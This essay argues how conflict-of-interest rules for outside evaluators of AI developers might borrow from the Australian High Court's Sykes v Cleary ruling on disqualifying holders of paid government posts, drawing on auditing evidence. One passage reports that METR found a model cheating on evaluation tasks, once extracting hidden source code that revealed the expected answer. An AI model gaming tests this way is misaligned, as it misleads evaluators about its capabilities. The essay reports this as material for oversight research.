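# Barring people paid by an AI developer from auditing it: Sykes v Cleary as a model for conflict rules

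## Who evaluates AI developers, and who pays them

Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, test their own models before release, and many also let outsiders do some of the testing. An evaluator is an outside person or organization that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. Governments, customers and insurers have good reason to want evaluators, because they can rarely look inside a model themselves. But many evaluators get something of value from the companies they evaluate, and someone who depends on a company for income may judge it leniently.

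Legislatures have long had to guard against governments using paid posts to influence the members who scrutinise them. The Australian Constitution bars from Parliament anyone who holds an "office of profit under the Crown", a paid post that depends on the will of the executive government. In *Sykes v Cleary* (1992), an election case, the High Court of Australia applied that rule to a state school teacher on unpaid leave. An AI developer could similarly use paid posts to influence its evaluators, but how far the comparison holds depends largely on who evaluates developers now and what evaluators and developers give each other.

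### What an evaluation consists of

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmation exercise, the assessor checks the developer's own work, perhaps by re-running its tests or tracing the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe. In a robustness exercise, the assessor uses different methods, which can include trying to break through the model's safeguards. In a supplementation exercise, the assessor designs a specialised test because the developer lacks the expertise or staff to do so. This last type looks more like contract labour than scrutiny, and a rule about independence matters much less there.

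For example, in June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it answers), a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire. METR tested the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

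The model cheated often, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, its estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly on the basis of other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The choice of how to count cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty, so it matters who makes that choice and what they stand to lose by it.

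Testers examine what a model can or will do, whereas auditors reach a formal conclusion by comparing their findings with a law, a standard or the developer's own stated policy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. On this scale, hardly anyone yet fully audits a developer. METR warns readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight".

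### Why evaluators depend on developers for access

Anyone can test a model that is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out with no company involvement. But evaluators who need unreleased models, raw reasoning or records of internal incidents have to ask the developer. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluation. Government testers also depend on developers for this access. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's models with their full chain of thought, but it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 without it.

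METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post it published. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

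METR got better terms for an exercise earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, and could redact that information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for volunteering all this. It took no fee for the work, so a rule based on payment alone would not address these pressures.

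### The ways value passes from developer to evaluator

The most obvious tie to a developer is a salary, but employees on leave or secondment are awkward cases. An employee on leave may intend to return. Employees on secondment work temporarily for the evaluator while the developer usually keeps paying them. Consultants work job by job without holding a post, so one person could advise a developer in spring and evaluate it in autumn. An audit fee is the developer's payment for the evaluation itself. When the developer also chooses the auditor, this is called the auditee-pays model. Shares can tie a former employee to the developer's fortunes for years after the salary stops, and a damaging finding could directly cost the holder money.

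Other benefits are indirect or in kind. Free computing credits are valuable because running a large model through long tasks is expensive. A developer or its staff can give a grant for an evaluator's general work without buying any particular evaluation. Early access to an unreleased model may cost the developer little money, but it lets the evaluator publish results that few others could obtain.

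An evaluator who hopes for a job offer from a developer might also soften a report before any money has changed hands, and no list of payments would reveal it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people have the mix of technical and governance skills that auditing needs, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to compete directly with developers for staff. People also move from developers to evaluators. METR (2025) announced that it had hired an economist who had last worked at OpenAI.

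### What current evaluators accept and refuse

METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models for dangerous behaviour, have quite different rules on taking money from AI developers. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It uses "significant free tokens" from developers (tokens are the units of text in which developers measure model use). Its policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Donors have been generous enough for METR to operate without AI company funding, and its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

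In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks developers to pay market value for its work, arguing that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in more established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

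There is a case for either policy. A fee at the market rate buys a defined piece of work and is arguably less compromising than a gift, which leaves an unspoken obligation. But an evaluator that depends on fees has to worry about the next contract. METR avoids that worry only as long as its donors keep giving, and its free tokens are themselves a gift. Refusing employees' money is also a choice. Kahn reports that AVERI, a new institute that campaigns for AI auditing but does not conduct audits, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive staff of frontier developers.

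Government institutes run on public money. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, names ten members of the network, including Australia, Japan, Kenya, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Public funding means the institutes do not need fees from developers, but they may still have an interest in the results, because the network also describes its purpose as building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI. That possible interest is a reason for care about government evaluators, but a rule barring people paid by developers would not cover it.

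### The FrontierMath dispute

In January 2025 a dispute began over a contract that combined several of these ties. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, had announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes it as a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score a little above 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, released just afterwards, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI, thanking it for its support.

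One of Epoch's contractors then complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who built the benchmark had not known about the funding. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and kept their problems out of email. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's account of the post.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract barred Epoch from disclosing who was funding the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of it. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

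Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 launch. Epoch now wrote that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, which does not quite match what Besiroglu had said. If Epoch's account is right, Epoch itself was responsible for part of the nondisclosure.

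It was also unclear what Epoch could verify. Besiroglu had mentioned a holdout set, a group of problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could check scores independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for the 25% score until it had run its own test. The eventual plan was a set of 50 problems, with OpenAI receiving the statements but not the solutions.

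Glazer thought the o3 score was legitimate. The more persuasive complaint in the *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* thread was that a good private benchmark gives a developer an advantage even without cheating. The developer can score many small experimental models against it and keep the changes that help, without training on the problems, and its rivals cannot do the same. OpenAI had also commissioned the test, owned the questions and run the model itself, yet readers had taken the o3 result for an independent measurement.

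Commenters disagreed about what had gone wrong. One objected only to the concealment, not to the money or OpenAI's access. Another, replying to a defence of Epoch's good intentions, said that good intentions only change how long people take to give in to their incentives. Openness would have resolved the first objection but not the second, which implies that Epoch should not have been in that position at all.

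Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, with a link to a conflict of interest statement. Epoch AI relies mainly on donors but still has commercial ties to AI developers. Its list of collaborations for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation for Google DeepMind, and its 2025 list includes model evaluations for xAI. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

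### Conflict, disclosure, recusal and disqualification

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge impartially also stands to gain or lose by the judgement. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer they are testing has a conflict even if the shares never affect the result.

Disclosure makes the conflict known and lets the person continue, as with Epoch's notice about OpenAI. Recusal means stepping aside from one task while keeping the position. An Apollo researcher with a stake in one developer, for example, does not work on that developer's evaluation but still works on others. Disqualification bars the person from the position, even if they are honest and open about the conflict. The teacher in *Sykes v Cleary* could not validly be elected, and telling voters about the teaching post would not have changed that.

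A disqualification of this kind would stop a person with a specified paid tie to an AI developer from evaluating that developer. Someone who audits OpenAI while on its payroll is an easy case. Apollo's fees, METR's free tokens, a former engineer's remaining shares and an evaluator's hope of a future job with the developer are harder cases. Barring people for any of these ties would leave few who know the models well enough to judge them. Rule-makers therefore have to decide which ties should exclude a person outright.

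## What Sykes v Cleary decided, and why

Phil Cleary, the teacher in *Sykes v Cleary*, had a very weak employment tie to government. He held a junior post, was drawing no pay, and was employed by the State of Victoria, while the Parliament he wanted to join scrutinises the federal government. The court still held that his post made his election invalid. Anyone writing a conflict rule for AI evaluators will meet similar cases, such as junior staff, people on leave, and people whose employer has only an indirect connection to the developer. The case did not concern AI companies, so the judges' reasoning can help only by analogy.

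### The words of section 44(iv)

Under section 44(iv) of the Australian Constitution, anyone who "holds any office of profit under the Crown" is "incapable of being chosen ..." in either house of the federal Parliament. The section makes exceptions for federal and state ministers and for some military pay.

The wording is much older than Australia. In the 1690s the House of Commons wanted to stop the king from winning over its members by giving them paid posts. A bill to exclude everyone who held such a post failed in 1694 because William III refused his assent, according to Twomey (2018), a constitutional lawyer at the University of Sydney. Parliament then wrote the exclusion into the Act of Settlement 1701. This would have removed every minister from the Commons and moved the government to the House of Lords, so Parliament repealed the provision in 1705 and replaced it with a narrower one,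 which it re-enacted in the Succession to the Crown Act 1707. Under that Act, a member who accepted a ministerial post lost the seat but could win it back at a fresh election while keeping the post. People who held other newly created posts could not sit in the Commons.

The first version had gone too far. Members of the Commons wanted to be independent of ministers, but they also needed ministers in the chamber to answer questions. Similarly, AI evaluators need a developer's engineers to answer questions, as OpenAI's staff did for METR. A bar on people paid by developers should allow this and only stop those engineers from acting as the evaluators.

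The formula reached Australia through the colonies. New South Wales adopted it in 1855 after a long dispute over whether appointed officials, such as the Surveyor-General, could sit in the legislature and vote against the government's policies. The worry was partly that officials would be disloyal to the government, and partly that the government would have too much influence over legislators. The concern that a seat might make someone a worse employee also appears in the reasoning in Sykes v Cleary.

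### The by-election in Wills

Cleary stood as an independent for the Melbourne seat of Wills after the former prime minister Bob Hawke resigned from it. The High Court of Australia's *Public Servants and Elections* (1992), which reprints the judgments, gives Cleary's employment history. He had held a permanent appointment in Victoria's teaching service since 1 January 1975. He took unpaid leave for almost two years from February 1990, returned to teach for two days in January 1992, earned $290.17, and went on unpaid leave again from 30 January for the rest of the school year.

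Cleary lodged his nomination on 20 March 1992, and the election took place on 11 April. He came first among 22 candidates, with 21,391 of the 63,801 first-preference votes. Bill Kardamitsis, for the Labor Party, had 18,784 and John Delacretaz, for the Liberal Party, had 17,582. Australian voters rank the candidates, and officials transfer the votes of eliminated candidates to each voter's next choice. After these transfers, Cleary had 41,708 votes, or 65.7 per cent, and Kardamitsis had 34.3 per cent.

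Cleary resigned from the teaching service on 16 April, while the count was still going on. The returning officer declared him elected on 22 April according to the main judgment, or on 23 April according to the dissenting judge. The difference doesn't matter, because Cleary had left his post before either date.

Ian Sykes, another independent, had received 364 first-preference votes. He petitioned the High Court, which sat as the Court of Disputed Returns, the court that hears challenges to federal elections. He argued that Cleary had held an office of profit under the Crown and that Kardamitsis and Delacretaz were foreign citizens. (The court also held, by five votes to two, that those two were disqualified because neither had taken reasonable steps to renounce his Greek or Swiss citizenship.)

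On 25 November 1992 the court ruled against Cleary by six votes to one. Chief Justice Mason and Justices Toohey and McHugh wrote a joint judgment, and Justices Brennan, Dawson and Gaudron adopted its reasoning about Cleary. Justice Deane dissented. Section 44(iv) depends on the post a person holds, so a court can apply it without examining anyone's motives. The court therefore did not need to find that the Victorian government had ever tried to influence Cleary, and it made no such finding. Avoiding the question of motive is a large part of the section's appeal as a model for evaluators, whose motives are just as hard to prove.

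### Why public service and a seat are incompatible

The joint judgment began with three policies that a House of Commons committee had identified in 1941. The first was that some public posts are incompatible with a seat in the House. The second was that the executive should not gain control of the House by filling it with people who hold executive posts. The third was that some ministers must sit in the House so that Parliament can control the executive.

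The judges then gave their own reasons why being a public servant was incompatible with being a member of Parliament. The public job would leave the person less capacity for a member's duties, and membership would make them worse at the public job. There was also "a very considerable risk" that public servants would share the political opinions of the minister in charge of their department, and would not bring a free and independent judgment to the House.

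The two reasons about competing duties do not apply well to evaluators. Evaluating a model can be a full-time job, but an engineer on leave from a developer has time to do it. A rule limiting outside commitments would be enough if overwork were the only problem.

The judges' concern about independent judgment applies much better to AI auditing. It covers more than bribes or threats, because the judges worried that public servants would come to agree with their minister. Similarly, an engineer who has spent years at a developer may sincerely believe that its safeguards are adequate and so ask fewer questions about them, even if no one at the company applies any pressure.

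But if the danger is shared opinions, a rule against holding a post is a rather crude remedy, because resigning doesn't change a person's opinions. Section 44(iv) would let a public servant of thirty years' standing resign and stand for Parliament at once, while it excludes someone who joined the service last week and disagrees with the minister about everything. The rule fits the concern about dependence fairly closely, because resigning removes the employer's power over the person's future pay.

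### Why a junior teacher counted

Cleary's lawyers argued that the rule should cover only important or senior positions. They relied partly on tax cases in which judges read "office" to mean a position of defined authority, such as that of a company director or club president. In other tax cases, judges required a permanent position that exists independently of whoever fills it.

The majority refused to apply these definitions to section 44(iv) because the meaning of "office" depends on its context. They said the section's main aim was to reduce "Crown or executive influence over the House". They found no historical support for limiting the rule to senior posts, and said such a limit would not give effect to all the policies behind it. The section had to cover "at least those persons who are permanently employed by government". The judges acknowledged that a teacher was not the typical public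 servant the rule was meant for, but held that the three reasons for incompatibility still applied to a permanent teacher.

This is more convincing as a reading of the history than as a description of schoolteachers. A teacher in the suburbs seems unlikely to absorb the education minister's opinions. The better argument for including junior posts is that they are numerous and cost little. A government that could hand them out freely might build up a block of dependent members without giving any of them a senior post. A line based on seniority would also lead to repeated disputes about which jobs count as senior.

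Rank at the developer is an even poorer guide for evaluators, because what matters is their influence over the evaluation, which may have little to do with rank. A junior engineer on leave from a developer would be one vote among many in a parliament, but might be one of three or four people writing an evaluation, and might be the only one who understands a particular test.

Another question was whether Cleary held an office at all. Teachers of his classification had no right to any particular position, and during his leave his employer described him as an "unattached" but "allocated" officer. The majority reasoned that the Victorian legislation defined an officer as a person who held an office, so an unattached officer still held one. It added that even if the state legislation led to a different result, Cleary remained a permanent employee of the Crown, which was enough for the purposes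 of the Constitution.

The second answer is more useful because it does not depend on how the employer labels its staff. Twomey notes an earlier argument by the legal scholar Campbell that if "office" meant a specific position, public servants on the unattached list would escape the rule while their colleagues would not, although both depend on the government in the same way. A developer's employee would likewise escape a rule based on specific positions if they were between projects, or if the company removed their job title for the duration of an audit.

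### Why unpaid leave did not help

The majority held that taking leave without pay did not change the character of Cleary's office or stop him from holding it. The judges relied on British parliamentary practice, including the 1839 case of Daniel Whittle Harvey, a member of the House of Commons who had become Registrar of Hackney Carriages and declined the salary. A committee found him disqualified anyway because the post carried a salary.

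The Australian government's lawyers had reached the same conclusion about leave more than seventy years before Cleary's case. Some federal employees had requested two months of unpaid leave to contest elections, and the Postmaster-General asked whether the government could lawfully grant it. Robert Garran, the secretary of the Attorney-General's Department, replied in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion No. 670* that leave made no difference: "Nothing short of a resignation of the office could remove the disqualification". Earlier advice, *Opinion No. 332* from 1909, was stricter. A public servant could campaign in his own time, but no one could nominate him until the Governor-General in Council had accepted his resignation.

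Officials did not always act on this view. In 1910 someone asked Garran about W. H. L. Smith, a Tasmanian railway officer who had been on unpaid leave from his nomination to polling day. Garran declined to advise because the question could by then arise only if someone petitioned the court. By Cleary's time, therefore, the rule was old and fairly clear, but a candidate could reasonably have thought that nobody enforced it.

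Neither the court nor Garran fully explained why unpaid leave should make no difference, even though it stops the pay and removes the conflict between two sets of duties. The best explanation seems to be that a person on leave can return to the job. Cleary was due to remain on leave until January 1993. Shortly before the poll, he had applied for long service leave on full pay for the last term of 1992, which he cancelled when he resigned. The judges recorded these facts without relying on them, but the facts show how much an employee on unpaid leave may still have to gain from an employer.

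Suppose an engineer takes six months of unpaid leave from a developer to join a team evaluating its next model. A rule that covered only current payments would let the engineer take part. But the engineer's next salary, and perhaps a promotion, depends on the company whose model they are evaluating. The court's approach applies here almost unchanged.

### Why a state post counted for the federal Parliament

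Cleary also argued that the rule did not cover jobs with a state government. The majority rejected this mainly because of the text. Section 44(iv) refers to "any" office of profit under the Crown, and the exception at the end of the section covers state ministers as well as federal ones. State ministers would not have needed an exception if the rule did not cover state posts. The records of the constitutional conventions of the 1890s support this reading, because they show that the drafters added the exception so that state ministers could stand for the first federal Parliament. The majority also said that a state public servant in the federal Parliament might face a conflict between obligations to the state and duties to the House.

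Justice Deane agreed with this part of the result. He pointed out that when the Constitution came into force, lawyers generally thought of the British Crown as one and indivisible, so they would have read "office of profit under the Crown" as covering posts under any of its governments. Garran had earlier thought that a state public servant held such an office, but in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion No. 505* he admitted that the question was "open to doubt".

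The majority's argument is hard to fault as an interpretation of the text, but it fits much less well with what they had called the principal purpose. As Twomey observes, the federal executive cannot influence members of Parliament by making them Victorian schoolteachers, because it does not control those jobs. The court therefore had to rest this part of the decision on incompatible duties. There was a British precedent in Sir Bryan O'Loghlen, who lost his seat in the House of Commons in 1878 by becoming Attorney-General of Victoria, even though the British government had played no part in his appointment. In *Re Lambie* (2018), the High Court put much more weight on executive influence and much less on incompatible duties.

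The choice between these two purposes affects whom a rule about evaluators would cover. An evaluator employed by a developer's rival does not depend on the developer for pay, and might even be too harsh. An evaluator employed by the developer's largest investor does not work for the developer either, but has an obvious reason to want its model to pass. A rule against conflicting loyalties would cover both, while a rule against influence alone would leave out the rival's employee and might not cover the investor's. A rule-maker should settle the purpose before drafting the definition, because the Australian provision has caused trouble by serving several purposes at once.

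### When "being chosen" begins

The majority had found that Cleary held a disqualifying post until 16 April. He could still succeed if the disqualification applied only on the day the result was declared. Cleary and the federal Attorney-General both argued for this reading, saying that a candidate becomes the chosen member only when the returning officer declares the result.

The majority rejected this on the ordinary meaning of the words. The people choose by voting, and the declaration is only "the announcement of the choice made". The judges were also concerned that a public servant who could resign after the poll could stand, win, and then decide whether to take the seat. Voters would not know whether a candidate intended to be eligible, and the result would depend on a private decision made after they had voted.

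The majority went further and held that "being chosen" refers to the whole process of election, of which nomination is an essential part. They compared section 43 of the Constitution, which prevents a member of one house from "being chosen" for the other. They reasoned that the drafters could hardly have meant to let a senator stand for the House of Representatives, wait for the count, and resign from the Senate just before the declaration.

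These arguments do not all support the same date. Cleary still held his post on polling day, 11 April, so he would have lost the case even if that had been the relevant date, as the majority pointed out. The objection to candidates who wait for the result is a good reason to reject the date of the declaration, and so is the comparison with section 43. But neither shows that the process of being chosen has to begin at nomination, since a teacher who resigned the day before the poll would give voters a clear choice.

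The case for applying the test at nomination therefore rests mostly on the idea that nomination is part of the process of choosing. The majority also cited *Harford v Linskey* (1899), an English case about a local election, in which the judges thought it "safest" to require candidates to be qualified when nominated. The stricter date mattered for Jackie Kelly, an air force officer who lost her seat in 1996 because she had transferred to the reserves after nomination but before polling day.

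### Why the whole election failed

Kardamitsis's lawyers asked the court for a special count, in which each vote for Cleary would pass to the voter's next preference. The court had allowed this in *In re Wood* (1988), after voters elected an ineligible senator. In a Senate election, however, parties present groups of candidates, and the court thought it highly probable that Wood's voters would have supported another member of his group.

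Wills was different, since Cleary was an independent competing for a single seat. Voters had ranked the candidates with him among them and might have ranked the others differently without him, so the majority thought a special count could distort what voters really wanted. They also noted that electoral law already treated the two houses differently when a candidate died before polling day. Officials adjusted the preferences in a Senate election, but a House of Representatives election failed.

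The court therefore declared the election void. No by-election followed because a general election was close, so Wills had no member until March 1993, when Cleary stood again and won.

The court was reluctant to guess what voters would have done without Cleary, and it is often just as hard to guess what an evaluation would have found without one of its evaluators. An evaluator influences which tests the team runs and how it interprets odd results, so deleting that person's section of the report may not be enough. But if colleagues can repeat the disputed test, they may be able to save the rest of the evaluation. Voiding an evaluation also harms people who did nothing wrong, just as voiding the election deprived the voters of Wills of their representative.

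### Justice Deane's dissent

Justice Deane accepted that a teacher on unpaid leave held an office of profit under the Crown. He disagreed only about timing. In his view a candidate had to be free of the post when the returning officer declared the result, and Cleary was. (He left open whether Cleary's nomination was valid under a separate electoral law, which required candidates to declare that they were already qualified.)

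Deane thought that the words "being chosen" could have either meaning. Section 44 overrides Parliament's views on who should be eligible, and it takes away a citizen's democratic right to take part in national government. He would therefore have applied it only as far as its words clearly required. If Parliament wanted candidates to qualify earlier, it could pass a law requiring that. The first federal Parliament had done so in 1902, but the provision was no longer in the electoral law by the time of Cleary's case.

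He also argued from the purpose of the rule. In his view, divided loyalty and executive influence are dangers only when someone is a member of Parliament and a public servant at the same time, which Cleary never was. An earlier deadline therefore burdens candidates without preventing any of the harm.

That burden fell on federal and state public servants, who made up more than a tenth of everyone employed in Australia at the time. Deane thought it unfair to make them give up secure jobs and seniority just to stand for election. To address this, legislators had passed laws allowing public servants to resign, contest an election, and return if they lost. Deane called this a "rather devious procedure" because the resignation only appeared to end the employee's connection with the government. He thought it would be better to let candidates take unpaid leave, then resign once it was clear they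 had won.

The majority have the better argument about the declaration. Deane rightly observed that a leading candidate might die before the result became official and so never become the member, but this hardly shows that the voters had not made a choice. The majority's concern about candidates who keep their options open until after the count is also serious, and Deane's only real response was that Parliament could legislate against it.

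The majority answers his argument about purpose less well. The joint judgment does not explain what harm an ordinary teacher causes by remaining employed between nomination and polling day. One possible explanation is that a department that can refuse leave, or refuse to take back a losing candidate, has some power over what the candidate says during the campaign. But the majority did not make this argument, and it applies almost as strongly to someone who has resigned and hopes to be reinstated.

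The majority more or less conceded the point about the burden. They accepted that there was "force in the view" that the field of candidates should be as wide as possible, but held that the answer became inevitable once nomination counted as part of the process. That is reasonable for judges interpreting a constitution they cannot amend, but it does not show that the rule is a good one. People drafting a rule for AI evaluators have no such text to follow, so they would have to defend the burden on its merits.

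The majority did not discuss resign-and-return arrangements, and here Deane seems to have found a real weakness. If the problem with unpaid leave is that the employee can go back, then a resignation with a guaranteed right to return has the same problem. Twomey thinks the reinstatement laws could be unconstitutional for this reason, but they remain in use. Under the South Australian Government's *Contesting Election Information Sheet August 2025* (2025), public employees who resign to contest an election and then return count as having been on unpaid leave for the whole period of their resignation, which is the status that did not prevent Cleary's disqualification.

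An AI developer could make a similar arrangement by accepting an engineer's resignation and agreeing to rehire the engineer after the audit, with any lost seniority restored. A bar that applied only to current employees would let that engineer do the audit, so it would also need to cover promises of future employment.

### The criticism at the time

About 800 people rallied in support of Cleary at the Coburg football ground two days after the decision, Lennon and Walters (1992) reported in *Coburg rally supports Cleary*. Cleary called the ruling "bad, unimaginative and unnecessary". The left-wing newspaper Green Left agreed with him in an editorial, *Who else 'profits'?* (1992). It argued that a modest government wage was hardly a "profit", that the rule dated from a time when a powerful monarchy threatened a weak parliament, and that independents, unlike many major-party candidates, often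 have to keep their jobs while they campaign.

The complaint about wages is the weakest of these. The rule had never depended on the size of the salary, and an ordinary wage can matter more to the person earning it than a large fee does to someone rich. The historical complaint is stronger, although modern governments also have jobs to give out. The point about independents is the strongest, and the majority did not answer it. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour those who have a party to support them. A bar on paid ties could similarly favour evaluators with savings or generous donors, who can afford to leave a developer's payroll.

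Academic criticism was similar but milder. Carne (1993), in *Kicking goals for democracy?*, warned that the decision could "impoverish the pool of representative talent", because so many potential candidates worked for federal or state governments. He also pointed out that it had left the voters of Wills without a member. The restriction still applies. The Victorian Public Sector Commission (VPSC) tells the state's employees that they will probably have to resign before standing in a federal election.

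A bar as wide as Australia's would do more damage in AI evaluation, where qualified people are scarce, than in Australian politics, where section 44(iv) left millions of people free to stand. Excluding people on the developer's payroll may be worth that damage, but excluding people with weaker ties is harder to justify if disclosure or recusal would be enough.

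## Choosing between a bar, recusal and disclosure

The High Court did not need evidence that a teaching salary would have affected Cleary's votes, because the Constitution already excluded people who held such posts. Someone writing a new rule for AI evaluators has no existing exclusion to rely on. Disclosure is probably enough if payment barely changes what evaluators report, but if it changes their reports a great deal, even honest people with a paid tie may have to stay out of the evaluation. The best evidence on the effect of payment comes from pollution control, credit rating and accounting.

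### Whether payment changes what auditors report

The closest thing to a direct test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit and normally choose and pay the auditors themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

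Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice the 24,000 that other plants reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

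The old system was corrupt. Auditors in the comparison group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do this.

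About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Part of the difference comes from a few comparison plants with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings.

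Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment, because it changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, how much they earned and how their work was checked all at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but nobody randomised their timing. The old fee was also often too low to cover the cost of the measurements, so some auditors probably invented readings to save money as well as to please the client. An AI evaluator who receives a good fee and actually runs the tests is in a rather different position.

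The experiment also did not exclude anyone. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The same firms reported more truthfully there. This is good evidence for changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, but it supports a bar on particular people only indirectly.

Credit rating offers a cleaner example of a change in who pays. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

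Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards the difference disappeared, because S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the issuers' interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. It occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

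But a higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switches by Moody's and S&P and finds that the agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they began to charge issuers. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to non-public information.

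Both accounts could be partly right. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found does not show which is correct, since private information might also matter most for weaker borrowers, who have the most to gain from a better rating. The argument about access is serious for AI, because evaluators can learn little about an unreleased model without the developer's help. However, METR obtained an unreleased model and its raw reasoning from OpenAI without taking a fee, so a developer can give evaluators access without paying them.

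Accounting firms long sold consulting to the companies they audited. According to Cain's doctoral thesis on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, many earned more from consulting than from auditing by 2000. But when DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed American companies, they found no significant link between consulting fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that a company might not survive. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and the loss of their reputation more than they valued the fees.

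This is probably the best reason to doubt that a bar is always necessary, but it depends on auditors expecting to face consequences for their mistakes. If a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people will blame the auditor. An AI evaluator who underestimates a rare danger may never be found out, because the danger may not occur for years, or at all.

### Bias that evaluators do not notice

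An auditor might knowingly soften a report to keep a client, or might sincerely come to share the client's view. The threat of punishment should deter the first auditor but not the second, who does not believe there is anything to hide.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. None of the problems had a clear answer under the rules. Half of the auditors read that they were working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and half for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

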